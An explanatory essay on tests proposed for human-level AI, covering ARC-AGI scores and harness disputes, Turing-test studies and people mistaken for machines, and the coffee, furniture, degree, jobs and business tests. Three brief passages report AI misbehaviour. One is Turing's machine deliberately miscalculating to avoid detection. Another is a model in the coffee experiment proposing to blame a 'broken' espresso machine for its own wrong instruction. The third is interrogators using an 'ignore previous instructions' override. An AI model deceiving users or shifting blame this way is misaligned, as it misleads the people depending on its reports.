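Machines took years to do well on the first version of ARC. In 2020, the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%, above the 64.2% that people averaged on the public evaluation puzzles.

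Progress on the next two versions was faster.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Best commercial model | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
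| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Sources differ on Fable 5.2's standard score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gave 81.2% in December. The foundation lists the model at 97.7% without naming the set-up, but a score so far above both figures almost certainly comes from an adapted set-up.

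In September, with an adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected machines to need more exploration than people, even in games the machines finished, but it reports that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules.

Training may explain some of the models' progress on the grid puzzles. Models receive the grids as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's output correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, perhaps millions of times. The people who came to the foundation's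 sessions had no such practice.

Narrow systems can also do surprisingly well. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This was about 12 times the score of o3, even though o3 could write software and hold a conversation. Much of the small network's skill must be "bought" in Chollet's sense, so a good score on ARC-AGI-2 can't be sufficient for AGI.

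ARC-AGI-3 is harder to beat this way because its private games differ from the public ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on that contest's public leaderboard without internet access. The system ran a compressed version of a freely available language model and did not retrain it on the test games. It tried a few actions at a time and recorded in files which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out. This resembles learning a new game much more than recalling a walkthrough does, even though the designer built the system for this contest.

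OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had already warned that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for such puzzles.

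### Do adapted set-ups inflate the scores?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the 99.9% score because the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's own harness. As with Pokémon, the harness made a large difference to the result.

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had tried this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Under the official harness of the time, the model lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. That harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

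The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses based on three public games, then tested them on the rest. On a version of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. A harness can contain its designers' solution to a particular kind of game, in which case the score partly measures the designers' intelligence.

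But people also have advantages in these games. They remember what they were thinking a moment ago, without having to reconstruct it from notes after each key press, and they bring years of experience with games and puzzles. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid 64 people on Prolific to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The dataset includes only completed games, so it can't be used to calculate a pass rate, but it shows what successful players drew on.

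In about a quarter of the 144 completed games, players compared something on the screen with something they already knew. One thought an object in the game bp35 was a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. The models made such comparisons about as often, including one between a game and peg solitaire. People were more likely than the models to explore without a particular theory. Half of the human records contained a rough description of a rule, such as that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14% of the models' records.

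The reply works for an adapted set-up that only preserves memory. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, and they contain no advice about ARC games. Deleting a model's reasoning after each move gives it a handicap that no human tester had. The reply is weaker for a harness that supplies a ready-made strategy, which is more like giving a player hints, and for one that lets models write and run code. With a third harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver for tu93, while the human testers didn't have a scratch pad.

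The choice between the standard and adapted set-ups greatly affects whether a machine has matched the typical successful player on nearly every level, but it matters much less for a comparison with the average tester. Even on the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for people, and it was playing private games that the foundation had made harder than the public ones used for the human estimate.

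## How often do people fail the Turing test?

In the Turing test, a judge decides which of two participants, a person and a machine, is the human, so the person fails whenever the judge picks the machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these tests with a five-minute limit, and the person failed 479 of them, or 47%.

### Turing's game and his forecast

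*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. If interrogators were wrong in 40% of the games with a man, a machine would have to fool them in about 40% of its games.

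Eight pages later, Turing predicted that by the year 2000 judges would make the correct identification at most 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the criterion. Nothing in Turing's paper implies that a machine thinks if it fools 30% of judges. He later became more cautious, and *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) quotes a revised prediction of "at least" a hundred years.

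Turing accepted that the game might be unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes so that fast, accurate arithmetic wouldn't give it away. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

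### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then had to choose which was human. The median game had eight messages.

Some of the language models received minimal instructions, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. Others were also given the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak program.

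| System | Judged human by students | Judged human by Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every game had one winner, so the person lost whenever the machine won. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, so interrogators mistook the real person for the machine 73% of the time. Even against ELIZA, people lost nearly a quarter of their games.

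A perfect copy of a typical person would win about half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so interrogators could tell it apart from the people to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. They suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

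Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Some thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

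The persona made a large difference, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, but they concede that the models couldn't easily work out for themselves how to seem human.

### People taken for machines

The confederate effect is the mistake of taking a person for a machine. The name comes from the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for the most humanlike program, where the organisers called the hidden people confederates.

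The computer scientist Stuart Shieber refereed the first contest, held in Boston in 1991, and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges each spoke to six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece, and each conversation had to keep to one topic. Three judges classified Cynthia Clay, a person who discussed Shakespeare, as a computer. At least one thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Overall, the judges were wrong in 3 of 20 verdicts on people (15%) and 8 of 60 verdicts on programs (13%). The organiser, Robert Epstein, counted only two judges who had mistaken a person for a computer.

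Kevin Warwick, who studies these tests, did much worse as a hidden human at Bletchley Park in 2012. Warwick and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that none of his six interrogators judged him to be human. In one conversation he referred to characters from the British television comedy *The Good Life*, and the judge apparently didn't recognise them. Another person at the event told a judge, "I do not have a name", and the judge decided this was a machine.

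People who only read the conversations make similar mistakes. In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry gave transcripts from the 2003 Loebner contest to 99 children and adults, and some readers mistook the hidden people, and even the judges, for machines. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that readers judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people.

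People also fail the Turing test when it is spoken. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges correctly classified only 70% of the spoken dialogues between two people.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, are another test of being human that people often fail. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call them a "reverse Turing Test", because a machine is the interrogator. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues reported that people read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time and took about 9 to 15 seconds. Bots described in earlier research got 99.8% right in under a second.

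### Eugene Goostman's excuses

In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman took part in five-minute tests at the Royal Society in London. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, call it the first machine to pass the Turing test. They treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, which a machine meets if judges fail to identify it correctly more than 30% of the time. Ten of Goostman's 30 judges (33%) failed to identify it correctly.

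At least four of those ten judges had marked Goostman "unsure", so at most six, or 20% of all the judges, called it human. Judges could also call both witnesses human, and at least four did. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to pick one witness as the human, so Goostman's 33% isn't comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%.

Goostman's persona was a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who wrote in English as a second language. The judges knew that some of the hidden people could be children, so they might excuse a misunderstanding from a boy with shaky English that would look mechanical from an adult native speaker. The program also avoided questions by replying with others, and the boy told one judge that his grandfather had taught him not to volunteer information.

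Warwick and Shah reply that Goostman didn't reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations. But at least three of the judges who took it for a human recorded that they had been talking to a non-native speaker, so the persona could have lowered their expectations even if Goostman never mentioned Odessa.

In the same games, at least four of the 30 judges called the person a machine. One judge gave a woman 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation, apparently because she had joked about left hands.

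An earlier program, PARRY, also had a persona that excused odd answers. It imitated a paranoid patient, for whom evasive or irrelevant answers seemed natural. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of PARRY and of real paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, responded with a parody, a model of a patient who never replies, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

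GPT-4.5's persona may also have made short, careless messages seem natural. Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks can't explain its success, because a machine has to seem more human than the real person it is competing with. This is a good argument for GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its games, although ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games with little more than tricks.

### Longer conversations and better judges

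Five minutes may be too short to tell a person from a bot. *Who are you?* describes an even shorter test, an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 Prolific users, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the shorter games, Prolific users had judged LLaMa to be human 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped. But they still did no better than chance at telling the human from either language model.

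In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to distinguish real group discussions from simulated ones, length had no significant effect either.

Some of the longest recent games took place in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail there because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

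The model also wrote its own persona. The researchers gave it the same description of the experiment as the human players and asked it to write suitable instructions, adding only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the person's. This weakens the objection that models pass only because researchers tell them how to seem human.

The games were less demanding than their length suggests, because each participant acted as judge and witness at the same time and judges asked about five questions on average. With only 36 games, the results are also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Judges did worst when they relied on style. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model could write it too.

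It isn't clear who would make a better judge. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the sport's facts and slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. This suggests experience of the subject may help more than experience of AI. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts in AI or psychology to future work. None of these experiments came close to the two hours of hostile questioning that some forecasting questions require.

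### A machine with an answer for everything

Better judges would not catch Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so programmers could in principle write the whole table in advance. Block argued that only the programmers would have done any thinking.

Even a table for very short conversations would be impossible to build. Jones and Bergen's interface limited messages to 300 characters. With only 26 letters and a space, a message of that length could take 27³⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴²⁹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

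Block can accept this, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and one imaginable exception is enough to show that humanlike conversation doesn't guarantee it. But real language models can't have stored replies to more than a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so a model that passes must be doing something other than looking up complete answers.

Turing had considered a simpler version of the problem, a machine that plays a recording of somebody reading a sonnet. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that we can't directly observe other people's feelings either, and normally assume that everyone thinks. He also imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that it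 wouldn't scan. A recording couldn't answer such questions. Follow-up questions are a good way to expose stock answers like Goostman's, but Block's table would contain the answers to those as well.

Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. People usually need years in a community before they can pass as members of it. This is a reasonable defence of a system that has to improvise its answers, but not of Block's machine, which looks up stored ones.

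According to Shieber, Block, who was also a referee at the 1991 contest, made the more practical objection that the test relies solely on the ability to fool people. ELIZA's results support him, since a program with no understanding of the conversation beat real people in 23% of games. Better questioning might reduce this problem. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The rules of the 1991 contest forbade judges to use "trickery or guile".

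## Which practical and scientific tasks have been proposed, and have machines done them?

Some proposed tests require a machine to produce a result that anyone can check, such as a cup of coffee or an assembled table, so passing doesn't depend on fooling a judge. Most adults could do either of these tasks. Other proposed tasks are beyond nearly everybody, such as working out general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911, which only one person did.

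Nobody seems to have measured what share of adults could pass any of these tests, so the last column of the table contains rough estimates.

| Test | Rule | Closest machine result | Adults who could pass (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (Wozniak) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Coffee in prepared kitchens; other chores in unfamiliar homes, 56% of the time | Over 90% |
| Flat-pack furniture | Assemble it from the parts and instructions | A very simple table | 80–90% |
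| Robot college student (Goertzel) | Enrol, attend classes and graduate | Good marks in written exams | 40–60% |
| Employment (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people are paid to do | Parts of many jobs | Most can do some jobs; nobody can do most jobs |
| Marcus's 2022 list | Do three of five tasks | Perhaps three, on a generous reading | About 10% |
| $1 million (Suleyman) | Make it online from $100,000 in a few months | Tenfold growth in a small simulated business | Well under 1% |
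| Marcus and Brundage's 2024 list | Do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Several of the easier tasks | Practically nobody |
| General relativity (Hassabis) | Derive it from what was known in 1911 | No published success | Practically nobody |

### Coffee in a kitchen the robot knows

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Assembly Magazine, he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could enter his Silicon Valley home and make him a perfect cup of coffee. In a common version, the robot has to find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug in an average American home, add water and press the right buttons.

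Neither version sets a time limit or a number of homes, and it is unclear whether the robot may practise first. Adults who can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen have usually made it in their own, so it seems fair to let a robot practise elsewhere, as long as the test kitchen is new to it. The 90% estimate assumes a kettle or a simple machine, and more people would fail with an espresso machine.

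Robots have been making coffee for years under easier conditions. None of the three robots described here had to enter an unfamiliar house and find the coffee. In January 2024, Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a Keurig, a capsule coffee machine, after training on videos of people doing it. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot arm that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen and can pour water into a cup held by a person. TechSpot watched Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, fill a filter with ground coffee, press it down and make an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View.

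Training a robot for one kitchen can take a lot of repetition. Fernando Flores, who trains humanoids by remote control, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) found that a simulated humanoid was better at sitting down on a chair in unfamiliar places if it had trained in more places. Tested in 100 unfamiliar places, it succeeded 43% of the time after training in one place, 64% after training in ten, 81% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. Sitting down is much simpler than making coffee, but the result suggests why a robot that works well in one kitchen may fail in another.

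Robot-control models have also been tested on making coffee in simulated kitchens. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tested one model 50 times on each of 50 kitchen tasks. The model turned on an electric kettle in 90% of attempts but put the mug in place for the coffee machine in only 44%. It completed the longer coffee-making task in 22%, even though it had trained on that task. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which introduced these kitchens, found that another model often failed because it didn't put the mug correctly under the machine.

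Results were worse without such training. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled a simulated robot in similar kitchens and succeeded in two of 30 attempts at coffee tasks. It failed all ten attempts to set up the mug and all ten to press the machine's button.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. A robot that completes each of six stages 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). People make mistakes in unfamiliar kitchens too, but someone who puts a mug in the wrong place will usually notice and move it.

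### Robots in thirty unfamiliar homes

The best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes comes from chores other than making coffee. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 in 30 homes where it had collected no training data. Humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

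According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot got credit for tidying a living room only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere.

That is close to the fair version of the coffee test, in which the robot knows how to make coffee but has never seen the kitchen. Figure also tested the model without its large dataset of human behaviour, and it succeeded in only 9% of trials. There was no human comparison group, but most adults could surely do all three chores in somebody else's home.

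Walking to the kitchen is probably not the main difficulty. The humanoid in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* succeeded in 91% of 360 real-world trials in six unfamiliar places, which involved walking to objects, sitting on chairs, getting through half-open doors, passing under obstacles and pushing boxes. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain that handling objects is harder because it needs more precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

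Demonstrations often make robots look more reliable than they are. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 5 December 2026) describes a video of a humanoid cooking a burger and then cleaning up in one continuous take, shown at four times normal speed. A single take rules out hidden cuts, but viewers can't tell how many earlier takes failed.

The roboticist Benjie Holson set out a series of household challenges in September 2025, when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat them within months. But Rivière and Denain note that Physical Intelligence, one of the successful companies, averaged a success rate of only about 52%. Completing a task once is much easier than doing it reliably every day, as a household robot would need to. The company had also collected training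 data for each task, though usually less than nine hours of it.

Two broader assessments from early 2026, both made before Helix 2.5, were pessimistic. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks. Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals in their lowest category, "early research stage", because robots had demonstrated only parts of the task.

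### A person as the robot's hands

In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, the blogger philh separated the thinking from the physical work by acting as the robot, sending Claude Sonnet 4.5 photos of a London flat and following its instructions. Claude struggled to find the kitchen. It then mistook a saucepan for a kettle, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. It never asked for a general view of the kitchen, so it never saw the counter with the real kettle. philh eventually got a drinkable cup of coffee, after giving Claude a good deal of help and adding milk and sugar without Claude's help.

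One commenter guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes in an unfamiliar house. The commenter also counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help, or one for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If such mistakes occur at random, Claude would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 1.6 minutes (2.3 × ln 2). The commenter called the data "extremely bad" because it came from a single cup.

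Later models did better in some homes. Readers reported that Gemini 3 Pro passed without any real mistakes and that GPT-5.5 needed only six minutes, with one minor lapse. Another reader said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had both failed badly. In one of these attempts, the model suggested telling the owner that the espresso machine was broken, when the model had actually told the person to press the wrong button. Every home was different, so these results can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that some models can already do most of the thinking if a person does the physical work.

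People might not be much better at giving instructions from photographs. A commenter who gives technical support for industrial equipment recalled needing 20 minutes to discover that a network cable was missing, even with live video. Repeating the coffee experiment with a human adviser would be an easy way to get a baseline, but nobody reported trying it.

Language models still have trouble when they control the robot themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November 2026 in which models operate a simulated humanoid. They get five practice attempts at each task, then ten scored attempts in new rooms. One of the ten tasks is to pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, spilling no more than 5%.

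The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across all tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found a similar gap between planning and control in an experiment with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes to do four programming tasks that had taken a team of people, helped by an earlier Claude, three hours. But its program for fetching a beach ball knocked the ball about without bringing it back. The people had also failed to write a working program, but after some practice they could fetch the ball with a hand controller, because they saw when the ball was going off course and adjusted.

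These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five tests of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system could complete at least four times out of five rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. In one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that within a year it would finish nine in ten at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

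No robot appears to have passed a published trial of the full coffee test. A robot looks close to succeeding once in an unfamiliar house, particularly with a capsule machine, but much further from succeeding in nine houses out of ten, as most adults could.

### Flat-pack furniture

In the flat-pack furniture test, also called the IKEA test, an AI sees the parts and instructions for a piece of furniture and then controls a robot to assemble it. The usual rule doesn't specify the piece, although the choice greatly affects the difficulty. In 2013, robots at MIT assembled an IKEA Lack table, which has a top and four legs, in ten minutes without human help. They worked out the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts, so they didn't need to read the instructions.

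Rivière and Denain set a harder version, in which the robot must assemble a piece of furniture comparable to IKEA's Nordkisa dressing table. The robot must not have trained on that piece, and it may take up to four times as long as an average person. In February 2026, the closest result they found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. It could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

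Robots have probably improved since then. In the tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart in all ten attempts. But that was one part in a simulation, and a dressing table has dozens of parts, some of which look nearly alike.

Most adults could assemble a Lack table, but fewer would assemble a dressing table correctly the first time, and many would put at least one panel on backwards. The estimate of 80 to 90% assumes they have a free afternoon and are allowed to correct their mistakes.

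### A degree

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed the robot college student test. The machine has to enrol at a human university, take classes like the other students and get a degree.

Language models can already do much of the written work. In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the submissions. On average, the invented students scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real ones. Newer models would presumably do better.

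But the invented students only took exams. They didn't attend seminars, work in a laboratory or remember in their third year what they had learned in their first. No robot has done all this and graduated. A language model's training data also covers most of the syllabus already, so its degree would be weak evidence that it can learn. Goertzel's condition that it take classes like other students doesn't solve this, because a student who already knows the course can attend the classes too.

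Nearly two in five Americans aged 25 or over have a bachelor's degree. As with finishing a video game, the share who could get one is at least this high, since many adults never had the money or the wish to try.

### Jobs

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. He suggested measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", where "these jobs" are the ones people ordinarily do. The test has no single pass mark.

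Nilsson hoped that researchers would build general systems that could learn different jobs, as people do, rather than a separate machine for each. If single-job machines counted, ordinary automation would raise the score. Salvador notes that five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and most of them repeat a fixed routine.

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, directly tests whether AI agents can do paid remote work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same brief and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work as at least as good as the freelancers'. The best agent succeeded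 in 2.5% of projects. The agents often submitted incomplete work or files that didn't open.

OpenAI's GDPval, published a month earlier, gave a very different impression. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, the figure for GPT-5.2 was about 71%.

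The two tests differ mainly in what the AI had to produce. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and mostly call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suit language models. The freelance projects often needed video, sound or 3D models, and one bad part could spoil the whole delivery. Neither test's results cover the models of late 2026, which are much stronger.

The human baselines also differ from the one for the coffee test. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a freelancer had completed, so its human success rate is 100% by construction. A random adult given a brief for an architectural model would probably do no better than the agents did. An employed person can do one job and could learn some others, but nobody could do most jobs in the economy.

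Robots do physical work best in workplaces that suit them. Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse robots handle items with over 99% reliability. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, and the customers accepted 99% of the work. Salvador reports that a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Each of these machines does a single task within a job, whereas a warehouse worker also has to deal with problems such as a torn label or a blocked aisle.

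### A million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, another founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 testing whether an AI could make $1 million on a retail web platform "in a few months with just a $100,000 investment". It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, and market and sell the product. People could still approve some steps, open a bank account and sign contracts. Suleyman meant this as a test of what he called artificial capable intelligence, a stage before AGI.

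It isn't clear whether the $1 million is sales or profit. A shop with a profit margin of 10% would need $10 million in sales to make $1 million in profit. People often repeat the test without the condition about a retail platform, but that condition matters. Without it, somebody could gamble the $100,000 at fair odds until it became $1 million or ran out, and would succeed 10% of the time.

The closest published results involve much smaller businesses. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine for a simulated year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average, more than ten times the starting amount, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Multiplying $500 is also easier than multiplying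 $100,000, since one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

Turning $100,000 into $1 million in six months requires growth of about 47% a month. A few experienced traders have probably done something similar, but most adults who tried would lose money.

### Gary Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022. Marcus listed five things that he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them:

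- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which extends the coffee test
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

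Most adults could do the first two. Some could also cook well enough for the third, but very few could do either of the last two. Even good programmers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

Machines have made the most obvious progress on proofs. Anthropic has announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely by itself in 11 days. Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs, so one success isn't strictly enough, but few examples would be much harder. Current models can also discuss whole novels and films in detail. On a generous reading, AI can already do three of Marcus's five tasks, although nobody has settled how few mistakes "reliably" allows. Cooking in an arbitrary kitchen is still out of reach, given the results for making coffee.

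In late 2024, Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The new list kept the films, novels, code and proofs but dropped the cooking task, leaving no physical work. It added writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The other three tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

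Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so it has to do at least one of the three prize-level ones. No person is known to have done eight, because a winner of a major literary prize would also need to write faultless software and formalise proofs. The discovery task will also be hard to judge, because AI has made its most striking discoveries in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

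### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did by 1915. The early cut-off is meant to exclude memorisation. A current language model can write out the theory's equations, but it was trained on textbooks that contain them.

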